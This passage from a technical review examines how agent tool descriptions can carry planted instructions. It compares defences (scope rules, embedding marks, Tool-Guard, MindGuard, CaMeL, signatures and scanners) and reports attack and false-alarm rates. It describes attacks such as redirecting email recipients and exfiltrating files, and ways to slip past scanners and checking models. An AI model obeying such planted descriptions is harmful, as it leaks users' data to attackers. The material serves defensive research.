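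A rule at the top that forbids anything the user did not ask for could fix this. It creates the missing conflict, but it also blocks useful guidance. For example, a user who asks for a report has not asked the agent to search the document store, but the agent may have to search it to find the report's ID.

Wallace and colleagues' definition of a misaligned instruction is better in this respect, because it includes instructions that are merely unrelated to the task. It would cover the clock tool's request for a private file if the model classified the file as irrelevant to telling the time. But a model that treats the file as necessary for the tool will classify the request as related to the task.

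An alternative is to limit what each source may give instructions about. A tool's description would then govern only the use of that tool, whatever the description's rank. Any instructions about email in the calculator's description would not be binding, even if the description were in the system message and the user had not specified an address.

A strict limit on scope would reject the clock's instruction, but it would also reject the document reader's advice to use `search_documents` first, because that advice concerns another tool.

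A looser rule would let the description state facts about its tool, including what the tool needs, but the agent would take any other action only if it judged that the user's request justified it.

| Rule | Document reader: search for the ID first | Clock: open a private file first |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, with descriptions ranked lowest | Follows | Follows |
| Strict scope: only calls to the tool itself | Ignores | Ignores |
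| Looser scope: facts about the tool, with other actions left to the user's request | Searches | Does not open the file |

Only the looser rule gives the right answer in both cases. The agent searches because the user wants the report and a search is an ordinary way to find it, so it treats the description as useful information rather than an order. In the clock case, the agent might believe that the tool won't work without the file. But a request for the time doesn't give it permission to open private files, so it should find another clock or ask the user.

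This is close to the Model Spec's principle of treating untrusted instructions as information. OpenAI's March 2026 explanation also requires models that fill in unstated details to do so while "carefully controlling real-world side effects". Opening a private file to tell the time would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

The looser rule depends on judgement, and some cases are much harder to judge than the clock example. In Microsoft's invoice example, the analyst might well want the agent to help detect fraud, so the agent can't be sure she would object to sending the bank-details tool a summary of unpaid invoices. The operator could settle this in advance by specifying which data each outside tool may receive.

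A rule that limits a tool's description to the tool itself also would not prevent other failures of documentation. It would allow a false statement that the tool keeps no records, because that statement is about the tool's own behaviour. It would also allow a developer to praise her own tool, as long as she didn't order the agent to choose it.

### How to train for scope

Researchers could probably teach such a rule using the existing methods with different examples. They could take an accurate tool description, plant one instruction in it that goes beyond the tool's purpose, and use context ignorance for that instruction alone. The preferred response would be the model's response to the original description, and the rejected response would be one that follows the planted instruction. Having planted the instruction, the researchers would know which part of the description the model should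 disregard.

They would need just as many examples of legitimate advice about other tools. Without these, the model could learn to ignore any sentence that mentions a second tool, much as GPT-5-Mini refused more harmless requests when its training did not penalise refusal. Wallace and colleagues planted their indirect attacks in search results, and Bolliger and Jäger in simulated tool outputs, so neither experiment shows how well this training would work for tool descriptions.

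Measuring the harm from this training would also require a different kind of test. The usual tests of over-refusal count harmless questions that a model declines to answer, but an agent that had learned to distrust documentation might never decline anything. It might instead ignore the document reader's advice, guess an ID and return the wrong report. Researchers would have to give the agent accurate tool descriptions, include some tasks that it could not complete without the advice in those descriptions, and compare how many tasks it completed before and after the training.

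## Can the architecture keep documentation from acting as a command?

Training can teach a model to rank text by its source, but the model still has to work out where each sentence came from. Engineers have tried to help by marking every word with its rank inside the model. They have also used controls outside the model to limit which tool descriptions it reads together, or to check its tool calls before they run.

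In tests, planted instructions succeeded much less often under both approaches. But the marking schemes would normally give a tool description the highest rank, and most of the outer defences still let the planning model read every description at least once.

### A mark on every token

A language model reads text as tokens (words or parts of words) and first replaces each token with a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The word "send" starts with the same vector whether it appears in the operator's instructions or in a stranger's email. To tell the two sources apart, the model relies mainly on delimiters, the special markers around each part of the input.

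*Instructional Segment Embedding* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that delimiters put the information about rank in only a few tokens, so it may fade over a long document, and that an attacker who learns the delimiters can exploit them. The survey *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls delimiters and role labels useful practices that don't create a hard security boundary.

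Wu and colleagues' alternative is to add a second vector to every token:

```
input(m) = token_vector(x_m) + segment_vector(h_m)
```

Here x_m is the token at position m, and h_m is its segment, which can be the system message, the user's message, outside data or the model's own output. The model learns the four segment vectors during fine-tuning, together with its other parameters. An attacker can't change a token's segment by what they write, because software assigns it separately from the text.

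To test this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta, on about 50,000 ordinary instructions. They then gave the model data containing planted commands to print the word "hacked." The model resisted an average of 50.6% of these attacks with delimiters and 66.4% with segment embeddings. The hardest attack faked an answer to the user's request and then added a new request. Resistance to it rose from 7.2% with delimiters to 40.4% with segment embeddings.

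When the training data also contained planted instructions, both versions resisted nearly all attacks of the kind they had trained on. When attacks placed the text differently, the version with delimiters resisted 82.9% of them and the version with segment embeddings resisted 90.3%. The quality of ordinary answers hardly changed. However, all the tests used single exchanges with small models, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against attackers who adapt to it.

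### Repeating the mark in every layer

A model passes its vectors through a stack of layers, and a mark added only at the start may weaken on the way up. Kariyappa and Suh (2025), in *Stronger Enforcement of Instruction Hierarchy via Augmented Intermediate Representations*, therefore add a mark at every layer:

```
x′(i, j) = x(i, j) + S_j[k_i]
```

In this formula, x(i, j) is the vector for token i as it enters layer j, and k_i is the token's privilege level. S_j is that layer's table of learned vectors, one per level. The model adds a mark once more after the last layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, three levels need 33 × 3 × 4,096 extra parameters, about 400,000 or 0.005% of the model.

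Kariyappa and Suh, at Nvidia, trained three small open models with each of the three marking methods. They trained every version first on about 52,000 ordinary instructions, then on examples containing planted instructions. In the second stage, they trained some versions to imitate correct answers and others with DPO.

Handwritten attacks almost never worked on any of these versions. The researchers also tried a much stronger attack, which uses the model's gradients to search for 100 tokens, usually gibberish, that make the model obey the planted command. The table gives this attack's success rate.

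| Model and training | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Marks in every layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, imitation | 38.0% | 48.1% | 4.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 29.1% | 46.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, imitation | 88.0% | 36.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, DPO | 32.0% | 7.7% | 1.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 77.0% | 19.9% | 11.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DPO | 13.0% | 4.0% | 2.8% |

Marks in every layer gave the lowest rate in all six comparisons. Kariyappa and Suh report that the rate was 1.6 to 9.2 times lower than with the next-best method, although the last row of their results shows a reduction of only about 1.4 times. Segment embeddings mark every token, but they did worse than delimiters in the smallest model. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, except in Llama-3.1-8B with imitation training, where the quality score fell by 4.2%.

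This kind of attack could suit tool descriptions because, although a person would notice 100 tokens of gibberish, usually nobody reviews the description. The attacker needs access to the model's parameters, which are public for open models.

### Rotating the data

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, mark data by rotating its vectors instead of adding anything to them. They leave the vectors of instructions alone. For data, they split each vector into pairs of numbers and turn every pair by 90 degrees:

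```
(a, b)  →  (−b, a)
```

The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters. The model only needs fine-tuning on ordinary instructions to learn what the rotation means. Zverev and colleagues used about 52,000 of these, with no planted instructions among them. On SEP, the public test of whether a model obeys stray commands in data, scores were 12 to 44 percentage points higher than with delimiters.

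They also measured how often planted instructions succeeded in two other test suites, BIPIA and StruQ. The figures below are averages over six models.

| Test | Delimiters | Segment embeddings | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text tasks | 14.7% | 12.3% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code tasks | 15.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, standard attacks | 45.6% | 46.2% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks in a new form | 45.0% | 50.8% | 36.0% |

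The models behind these averages differed widely. In the last row, nearly all the gain came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, while the other four models barely changed. Segment embeddings did little better than delimiters here, and sometimes did worse, which conflicts with Wu and colleagues' results.

To look for an explanation, Zverev and colleagues trained a simple classifier at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B to tell instruction tokens from data tokens. With segment embeddings, the classifier was perfect in the early layers, but in later layers it was only about as accurate as with delimiters. With rotation, it stayed more accurate throughout. This fits Kariyappa and Suh's concern about marks that are added only at the input layer.

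The researchers also showed that the mark itself affects behaviour. They took a model trained with rotation and gave the planted text the vectors used for instructions, without changing its wording. The model then obeyed the text almost twice as often.

*Semantic Overlays* (2026) takes the idea further by computing each mark from the model's current representation of the text. In one experiment, the researchers marked passages in one language as being in another. The learned mark mostly cancelled the direction that encoded the real language and added the direction of the claimed one. A constant vector can't do this because it doesn't change with the text. A privilege mark of this kind might cancel some of what makes a planted sentence look like a command, but the language experiment doesn't show that it would.

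The same work offers some support for using separate marks at each layer. When the researchers learned a separate vector for every layer, the vectors for neighbouring layers pointed in similar directions (a cosine of 0.74, where 1 means the same direction), but those eight or more layers apart were almost unrelated (0.06). However, these vectors encoded qualities of the text other than privilege.

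### Which mark does a tool description get?

None of these experiments tested poisoned tool descriptions, but their rules for marking tokens show what would happen if a framework put the descriptions in the system prompt and the software marked each token by its position in the input.

| Scheme | Available marks | Mark for a description in the system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Segment embeddings | System, user, outside data, model output | System, the highest |
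| Marks in every layer | Instructions (system and user together), data, model output | Instructions, the highest |
| Rotation | Instructions, data | Instructions |

All three would give a stranger's text the operator's mark. Moving the descriptions into the user's message wouldn't help with Kariyappa and Suh's levels, because system and user text share the top level. Better marking could do harm, because a model that follows marks more reliably would also be more likely to follow a wrong one. The rotation experiment, in which the instruction mark nearly doubled obedience, gives some reason to worry about this.

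The obvious fix is to label text by its author. A host receives each description from a particular server, so it could add the server's name when it assembles the input. Zverev and colleagues make a similar assumption about documents, that software always marks external files as data.

But "data" may be the wrong label for documentation. These models learn to process data without obeying it, and they score higher on the SEP test when they ignore any command it contains. If a tool description is marked as data, a model might still learn from it that `read_document` returns at most 200 pages, but ignore the advice to use `search_documents` first.

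Documentation probably needs its own mark. Wu and colleagues say developers can add segment types to suit an application, and Zverev and colleagues suggest additional rotations for more levels. The mark would only identify the text, so the model would still need training in what a description is allowed to control.

### Planning with suspect tools kept apart

Companies that use a model through a provider's interface can't change its layers, but they can change what it reads. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis and Virginia Tech (2026) propose a defence called Tool-Guard, based on what they call isolated planning. It targets descriptions that cause an agent to misuse another, legitimate tool.

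In the Tool-Guard example, a user asks for a bank transfer, and the description of an account-backup tool contains an instruction to email the account details to an outside address first. The email tool is harmless and the user may need it, so removing it after spotting the bad call would be a mistake. Tool-Guard is instead meant to let the agent use the email tool without reading the backup tool's description at the same time.

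It keeps two lists. The "influenced" list starts empty, and the "others" list starts with every tool. Each step of a task then goes as follows:

1. The planning model proposes a next action twice, once for each list. It sees only the descriptions on that list and can answer that no tool is suitable.
2. If only one answer is a tool call, Tool-Guard takes it. If both are, it picks one by a fixed rule or at random.
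3. A language model checks whether the call fits the user's request and the steps so far. A separate check looks at whether the arguments, such as a recipient or account number, come from the request or from earlier results.
4. If the call passes both checks, it runs. If it fails either one, the tool in that call moves to the influenced list and planning starts again. The same call gets at most three attempts.

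The tool that moves to the influenced list is usually the one targeted by the poisoned tool's description. In the bank example, the email tool moves, so the next plan that could use it no longer includes the backup tool's description. But the planner had every description in the first round, so the checks have to catch the first bad call.

The researchers tested this on AgentDojo, a public benchmark with 97 tasks in simulated banking, messaging, travel and office settings. They poisoned about 40% of the tools in each setting, choosing ones that agents rarely use.

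| Model | Attack success: before → after | Tasks completed, no attack: before → after | Tasks completed under attack: before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.3% → 2.1% | 76.3% → 72.2% | 54.6% → 58.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% → 1.0% | 65.0% → 68.0% | 59.8% → 58.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.0% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 78.4% | 57.7% → 50.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% → 0.0% | 60.8% → 62.9% | 27.8% → 37.1% |
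| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 4.1% → 1.0% | 69.1% → 69.1% | 72.2% → 67.0% |

Tool-Guard greatly reduced attack success on the models that were vulnerable, cutting successful attacks on GPT-4o from 42 to two. Task completion rose in some cases and fell in others, and many of these changes may be noise. When the researchers repeated the GPT-4o test five times with Tool-Guard on, the completion rate had a standard deviation of more than four points. Tool-Guard also didn't fully undo the disruption from poisoned descriptions. With it on, GPT-4o completed 72.2% of tasks without an attack but only 58.8% under one.

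Other defences did worse against the same kind of attack on GPT-4o. Repeating the user's request after every tool call didn't help. Progent, which uses security policies to restrict tool calls, reduced the attack success rate from 32.0% to 19.6%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack also fell, from 73.2% to 43.3%. This was a demanding test, because the researchers had added text to the poisoned descriptions to mislead Progent's policy generator.

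In tests with GPT-4o-mini, Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens as an undefended agent when there were no attacks. Tasks took about 3.7 times as long overall. An average banking task went from 4 seconds to 15, and a travel task from 12 to 40.

### What the isolation contributes

The researchers also tested Tool-Guard with parts removed, again using GPT-4o. The results show how much of the protection comes from keeping the lists apart.

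| Version | Attack success | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 2.1% | 55.7% | 26.8% |
| Checks, with suspect tools hidden | 3.1% | 62.9% | 41.2% |
| Full Tool-Guard | 2.1% | 72.2% | 58.8% |

The checks alone blocked as many attacks as the whole system, so security depends mainly on a language model's judgement of each call. Isolation's benefit was that the agent could recover after a blocked call and finish the user's task.

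The checking prompts in the paper's appendix are lenient. One has the model accept a tool unless it is completely unrelated to the task, and the other has it flag arguments only if they contain "clear attacker patterns". The paper's sample attack sends money to an account number that begins with "EVIL", which is a very clear pattern, so an ordinary-looking account number would be a better test. When the researchers instead had the checks reject calls unless there was a reason to accept them, attack success stayed near zero.

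The appendix also differs from the main text on how strictly the system separates the descriptions. According to the main text, the planner works on each list separately, but the planning prompt in the appendix includes both lists, with an instruction to choose from only one. If the tests used that prompt, the planner could still read the poisoned description, and the isolation depended partly on the model following that instruction. The main text also states that poisoned descriptions never reach the checks, but in the appendix the alignment check receives the description of the chosen tool. That is usually harmless, because the chosen tool is normally the victim.

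Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard against attackers who knew about it. Falsely stating in the tool descriptions that the extra step was legitimate never worked. A program that repeatedly rewrote the descriptions to get past the checks succeeded 2.1% of the time on GPT-4o-mini, compared with 15.5% without Tool-Guard. The checks worked less well on honest requests that resembled attacks. One of the tasks that failed with GPT-4o was to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague.

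### Tracing a call through the model's attention

Checking whether a call looks reasonable doesn't reveal which text caused it. In *MINDGUARD*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to identify that text using the model's attention, the mechanism by which it weighs earlier tokens when it produces a new one. Several of them also worked on MCPTox.

After the model writes a tool call but before the call runs, MindGuard divides the model's input into sources: the user's request, each tool's description and each earlier result. It analyzes the call's tool name and arguments separately, since a planted instruction may change only one of them. It combines the attention scores from all layers and removes tokens that attract attention everywhere for reasons unrelated to their meaning. For each source, it then adds up the squares of the remaining scores, so many tiny values count for little.

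The result is a weight w for each source. For the description of any tool that the agent did not call, MindGuard computes

```
ratio = w(uncalled tool) / [ w(user's request) + w(called tool) ]
```

and raises an alarm if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold. Suppose a call sends an email, and the weights for the recipient's address are 0.4 for the user's request, 0.1 for the email tool and 0.6 for a calculator. These numbers are invented. The ratio is 0.6 / 0.5, or 1.2, which is over a threshold of 0.9, and MindGuard names the calculator as the source.

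The researchers tested five small open models on calls from MCPTox, running two of the models both with and without reasoning. When they compared poisoned calls with calls made in a clean context, average precision (which summarises how trustworthy the alarms are across all thresholds) was 94% to 99%. It was 82% to 98% in a harder comparison, where the normal calls came from contexts containing a poisoned description that the model had ignored. When MindGuard detected an attack, it identified the right tool at least 95% of the time. It added less than a second of processing time and no tokens.

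The threshold sets a trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms. These are the results for Qwen3-8B without reasoning:

| Threshold | Poisoned calls caught | False alarms, poisoned text present | False alarms, clean context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100% | 38.9% | 7.5% |
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 13.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.7 | 94.1% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| 0.9 | 91.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than caught attacks. With reasoning on and a threshold of 0.9, MindGuard caught 87.4% of poisoned calls and raised false alarms on 0.4% of clean ones. If 10 calls in 10,000 were poisoned, it would catch about 9 and raise about 40 false alarms. The estimate of 40 is rough because the 0.4% rate comes from only about two calls out of 465.

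MindGuard needs the model's internal attention scores, which providers of closed models don't normally share. An operator could use it with an open model on its own computers, and a provider could offer it as a service, but most companies that build agents on a closed model could not run it themselves. Attention also suggests influence without proving it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might find wording that changes the model's decision while attracting little attention. They argue that this would be difficult, but did not test an attack designed to do it.

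### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, enforces its rules in software outside the model. It separates control flow (which actions happen and in what order) from data flow (which values go into each action). As *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes it, one model writes the plan from the user's trusted request. Another model reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but can't call tools. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from, and applies security policies before every call.

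Suppose a user asks the agent to find a meeting time in an email and add it to her calendar. The planning model decides to read the email, extract a time and create an event, and the other model extracts the time. If the email contains an order to forward the user's files, that order can't add a step, because the model reading it doesn't control the plan. The email could still supply a false time. The policies limit the damage from false values, for instance by preventing the agent from sending confidential data to an address that came from an email.

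CaMeL stopped nearly all the instructions that AgentDojo planted in content returned by tools, while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes weaknesses in the interpreter. Plans are written in a restricted form of Python, and features of that language make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

CaMeL keeps hostile emails away from the planner, but it doesn't keep out hostile tool descriptions. The planner needs the descriptions to determine which tools exist and how to call them, so it reads them along with the user's request and bases its plan on both.

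### One email through two designs

Suppose a user writes, "Email the March report to anna@example.com." The agent has already fetched the report. It also has a calculator tool whose description falsely claims that the email tool now requires all messages to go to a different address.

In CaMeL, the planner reads the request and both descriptions, follows the false rule and writes a plan that sends the report to the attacker's address. Because the interpreter treats the planner as trusted, it records the address written directly into the plan as coming from the user. A policy that allows only recipients chosen by the user then lets the email through.

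Wang and colleagues describe this failure in a case study, but they did not measure how often it happens and left CaMeL out of their main comparison. CaMeL's developers could prevent this error by having the interpreter confirm that the address appears in the user's message. This check wouldn't work for every value, because a planner must fill in many details that users never mention.

In Tool-Guard, the planner also starts with both descriptions and may propose the same bad call. The call fits the task, since the user asked for an email, but the argument check should reject it because the address appears in neither the request nor any earlier result. The email tool then moves to the influenced list. In the next round, the planner should answer that nothing is suitable for the other list, which has no email tool. For the influenced list, it sees the email tool without the calculator's description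 and should propose Anna's address. That call passes, and Anna gets the report.

| Stage | CaMeL | Tool-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Planner reads the calculator's description | Yes | Yes, in the first round |
| First proposed recipient | The attacker | The attacker |
| Check on the recipient | Passes, as a value "from the user" | Should fail, as an address with no known source |
| Result | The attacker gets the report | Anna gets the report |

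Tool-Guard does better here because it doesn't rely on the plan matching the user's wishes. But if its check was wrong in the first round, the report would be gone before any isolation began.

### How much influence should a description have?

A planner that no description could influence would not know what its tools do. The realistic aim is to bound that influence. Wang and colleagues put this as a formula, in which a call is secure if

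```
influence(description i, call) ≤ θ    for every malicious tool i
```

where θ is a fixed limit. Since nobody knows in advance which tools are malicious, MindGuard in practice applies a limit to every tool except the one in the call.

How much a tool description influences an agent is an imperfect guide to whether that influence is legitimate. If the description of `read_document` says to use `search_documents` first, the agent searches largely because of the description of a tool it hasn't called. MindGuard could flag this as poisoning, and its tests don't report false alarms on such advice separately. Tool-Guard instead checks the call against the user's request, and its instructions explicitly allow steps that gather information for the task. This is closer to the rule that a description may inform the agent, but the user's request determines what the agent may do.

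Microsoft's invoice example is difficult for both MindGuard and Tool-Guard. The bank-details tool's description contains an instruction to include a summary of unpaid invoices in the tool's own arguments. MindGuard allows a tool's description to influence calls to that tool, so it could flag only the earlier call that fetched the invoices. Tool-Guard's check on the arguments might also pass, because the figures come from an earlier result. Its other check would have to detect that validating bank details doesn't require invoice figures.

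CaMeL's approach is stronger in this case, even if the planner is misled. An operator could set a policy against sending invoice data to outside servers. The interpreter would trace the summary to the company's accounts and block the call, however convincing the description was. The description could still waste the agent's time or make it fetch unneeded invoices, but the supplier's figures would stay inside the company.

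## Can documentation be checked before it is relied on?

Before an agent relies on a tool's description, software can check whether the text has changed since someone approved it, whether the wording looks suspicious, whether the text matches the code, and whether the tool behaves as described. Each check finds problems that the others miss, but none reliably finds a plausible instruction that the author planted from the start.

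| Question | False description | Sales talk | Planted instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the text changed? | Only if the author added it after approval | Only if added after approval | Only if added after approval |
| Does it look suspicious? | No | Crude praise at most | Some, mainly blunt commands |
| Does it match the code? | Yes, where the code is available | Only false claims about what the tool does | Rarely |
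| Does the tool behave as described? | Errors that show in the results | Shows which tool works better | No |

### Has the text changed?

Shaikh and Montaruli propose that frameworks store a hash of every approved description and schema, and warn the operator or reject the tool when a later version doesn't match.

A hash shows that a text has changed, but not who wrote it. A digital signature can help identify the author. The author uses a private key to compute a signature from the text, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text.

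Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, combine signatures, version numbers and renewed approval in a proposed extension to MCP. The client decides what to do with each tool definition it receives as follows:

| What the client finds | What it does |
|---|---|
| A missing or invalid signature | Hides or blocks the tool, or shows a warning |
| A tool the user has never approved | Asks the user |
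| A newer version | Asks the user |
| The same version with a different hash | Logs possible tampering and asks the user |
| An older version | Allows it, warns or blocks, depending on local policy |
| The same version with the same hash | Accepts it |

Bhatt and colleagues published demonstration code but no measurements, so nobody knows how often the system would stop an attack or how often it would interrupt the user over a legitimate update.

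Signatures work best against impersonation. In one example, an attacker copies the name, description and schema of a document scanner and names the same company as the provider. The agent can't tell the two tools apart by their text, but the attacker can't sign the copy with the company's key. The client still needs a trustworthy way to learn which public key belongs to the company.

Bhatt and colleagues use the term "tool poisoning" for this kind of impersonation, so their claim that signatures prevent it doesn't cover an instruction that a tool's real author plants in her own description. She can sign the description, and the signature will be valid. If the first version the user approves is false or contains a planted instruction, ETDI will protect that version from changes.

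An author has no practical way to write a harmful description with the same hash as an approved one. Exploiting the approval step would be easier. For example, the author could hide one harmful sentence among twenty honest corrections and hope that the user approves the changes without reading them carefully. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that renewed approval needs careful design to remain usable.

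### Does the text look suspicious?

A scanner can examine a tool description that nobody has seen before. Shaikh and Montaruli built one with three simple rules. It flags a description that contains a command followed by a tool name or web address, contains encoded text, or is longer than 500 characters. They ran it on the 95 tool descriptions from their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 harmless descriptions from ten public servers, including GitHub's.

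| Rule | Attack scenarios rejected | Harmless descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Command pattern | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| Over 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of the three | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The command rule alone would have rejected the same 20 scenarios as all three rules together, and it would have flagged only six harmless descriptions. The length rule also penalises careful authors, because descriptions that meet Hasan and colleagues' standard tend to be long.

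Six of the nine false alarms came from descriptions that mentioned another tool on the same server, such as "Use read_text_file instead". The advice in `read_document` to use `search_documents` first would probably trigger the same rule. Twenty-five attacks went undetected. In some, the instruction was outside the description; in others, it was phrased as a policy, written in another language or hidden in invisible characters.

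A false-alarm rate of 7.2% sounds low, but an agent may have many tools. With 50 harmless ones, the expected number of false alarms is

```
50 × 0.072 = 3.6
```

and if alarms occur independently, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.928⁵⁰, or about 98%. With only 125 descriptions in the test, the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 13%, which would mean two to seven false alarms. Now suppose that one of the 50 tools is poisoned and the scanner has a 44.4% chance of catching it. It would then raise about 0.44 correct alarms and 3.5 false ones on average, so only one alarm in nine would be correct.

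A company with a security team could still use the scanner. A reviewer would read roughly four flagged descriptions when the agent was set up, and the software could store hashes of the ones she cleared so that the scanner flagged them again only if the text changed. But a poisoned tool could still pass the scan. The scanner is also public, so an attacker can run it on each draft and publish one that passes.

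### Adding a second model and runtime rules

A language model can catch wording that a fixed rule misses. *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2025) tests a defence with three layers. Signatures prevent changes after approval, a second model judges whether the description and the planned use of the tool are safe, and fixed rules block risky patterns when the agent runs. The figures below come from a revision of the December 2025 paper that tests GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and a model the researchers call LLaMA-3.5.

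The test simulated an office assistant with six tools. The researchers poisoned tool descriptions with phrases milder than those in most other studies. For example, they wrote that a tool for finding project documents would also "prioritize employee-related context for improved operational accuracy".

| Defence | Poisoned calls blocked | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing safeguards only | 41.2% | 93.5% | 4.83 s |
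| Signatures | 47.0% | 91.8% | 5.07 s |
| Fixed rules | 51.5% | 87.1% | 5.47 s |
| Second model | 63.6% | 81.2% | 5.87 s |
| All three | 72.2% | 78.4% | 6.45 s |

The second model contributed most. Signatures added only about six percentage points, which is unsurprising because they don't protect against text that was already bad when it was signed. In a related test, the full defence reduced unsafe calls from 36% to 15%.

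With the full defence, tasks took a third longer, and the share that failed more than tripled, from 6.5% to 21.6%. The researchers also report these failure rates as the false-positive rates, so the two are not separate evidence. If one request in a thousand met a poisoned description, the full defence would block about 0.31 more attacks per thousand requests but cause about 151 more tasks to fail, or nearly 490 failed tasks for each extra attack blocked. That might be acceptable for an agent that makes payments, but hardly for one that looks up the weather.

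These figures may be unreliable. A separate table gives false-positive rates of 28.2% for the second model alone and 21.8% for all three layers. A defence that blocks a call whenever any layer flags it must block at least as many legitimate calls as each layer does alone, so the figures must be wrong or come from different runs.

The false alarms occur partly because honest authors use the same language. Jamshidi and colleagues collected 420 real descriptions and found phrases they consider risky, such as "automatically verify" or "include relevant context", in 24.5% of them. A model that treats these phrases as warning signs will flag many ordinary tools.

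Because the second model reads the same text as the agent, an attacker could also word a tool's description to mislead both. When the researchers changed a description by about three tokens, agents chose the poisoned tool 19% of the time and the defence blocked 69% of attacks. With changes of about twelve tokens, the figures rose to 34% and 79%. Attackers therefore have a reason to keep changes small, although small changes also work less often. Filters also did little to help in Liu and colleagues' tests.

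### Does the text match the code?

Comparing a tool's description with its code can reveal a false statement even when the wording is ordinary. Shi and colleagues' detector does this, and a registry could run it on each new version of a tool. At the rates they measured, it would flag five or six of an agent's 50 tools, nearly all of them correctly, and miss about one whose description doesn't match its code. The scanner would raise three or four alarms for the same agent even if every description were harmless. But the detector only checks whether the description matches the code, so it could pass an accurate description that also contains a planted instruction.

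Comparing a tool's documentation with its code is harder to game than scanning the documentation for harmful instructions. An author can get past a scanner by rewording the instruction, but the simplest way to pass the comparison is to describe the code accurately, which is the purpose of the check. A dishonest author has to work harder, perhaps by making the code behave differently under settings the detector can't see, or by planting text for the judging model in the code's comments.

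With a remote server, she needs none of this, because she can keep the code private or change it after an inspection.

Bhatt and colleagues illustrate this with a "Daily Wallpaper" tool. The user approves version 1.0, which downloads a picture and sets it as the background. Weeks later, the provider changes the program on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents for financial terms and uploads what it finds. The provider still labels the tool version 1.0 to avoid a new request for approval.

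One proposal is to add a hash of the tool's interface contract to the signed definition. The contract is a technical file that lists the requests a service accepts and the replies it gives. Any change to it would then require a new version and the user's approval. This would catch a provider who adds a new kind of request, but not one who changes the service's code without changing the contract. The client also can't confirm that the provider's server follows the contract.

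In this case, the permissions in ETDI look more useful than the hash. The user allowed the tool to reach the internet and change the wallpaper, not to read documents. If the host enforced those limits, it could stop the tool from searching documents without knowing that the code had changed. It couldn't protect a file that the user had deliberately sent to a remote tool.

### Does the tool behave as described?

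An agent can learn what hidden code does by calling the tool and looking at the results. In an early version of this idea, *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a model invents a request a user might make, tries to fulfil it with the tool, and reflects on the result before trying again.

Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, use such trials to rewrite the documentation. Their system, DRAFT, divides the work among three roles for a language model:

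1. The explorer writes a realistic request, calls the tool and records the result. If the request is too similar to an earlier one, the explorer writes another before making the call.
2. The analyser compares the result with the documentation and suggests corrections.
3. The rewriter revises the text and proposes what to try next.

DRAFT calls a tool and rewrites its description based on the results, stopping when two successive versions are nearly the same. For example, the original description of a film-database tool contained a note about a recent update. After DRAFT looked up a person by number and received a birthday and other details, it wrote a description that explained what the tool returns. Another tool was promoted in its documentation as helping businesses build sustainable products, but it returned only "I'm a teapot", an old programmers' joke.

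Later work ran the trials during the agent's real tasks. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) introduced a test with deliberately poor documentation and a system called ToolObserver, which revises the documentation based on an agent's attempt at each task. In simple function-calling tasks, the agents initially had a description of each tool but no information about its parameters. They kept calling the tools without arguments and failed every task. ToolObserver's documentation raised the success rate to 86%, compared with 95% for perfect documentation.

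When the tools had only meaningless names, GPT-5 completed 80% of tasks with ToolObserver's documentation and 44% with documentation from Fang and colleagues' method, which tries each tool separately. ToolObserver also used far fewer tokens, because it explored only the tools the task required.

The gains were smaller in two harder tasks. In one, GPT-5 played chess by choosing among engines that each suggested a move. In the other, it answered difficult questions using search tools that covered different subjects.

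| Task and measure | Poor documentation | ToolObserver | Perfect documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engines for different stages of a game: best one chosen | 23.5% | 40.1% | 64.4% |
| Engines of different strength: best one chosen | 24.9% | 29.1% | 100% |
| Nine specialised search tools: correct answers | 18.1% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| The same tools plus a general search: correct answers | 21.8% | 22.1% | 27.8% |

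The gain in the last row is about two of the 747 test questions. For chess and search, the model that edited the documentation also saw the correct answers or the outcomes of the training tasks, which an operator might not have.

Trials can create a new error. In one case, Fang and colleagues' method gave the strongest chess engine a vague description and the second strongest a clear one. The agent then kept choosing the second strongest because its description was better, even though nobody was trying to promote that engine.

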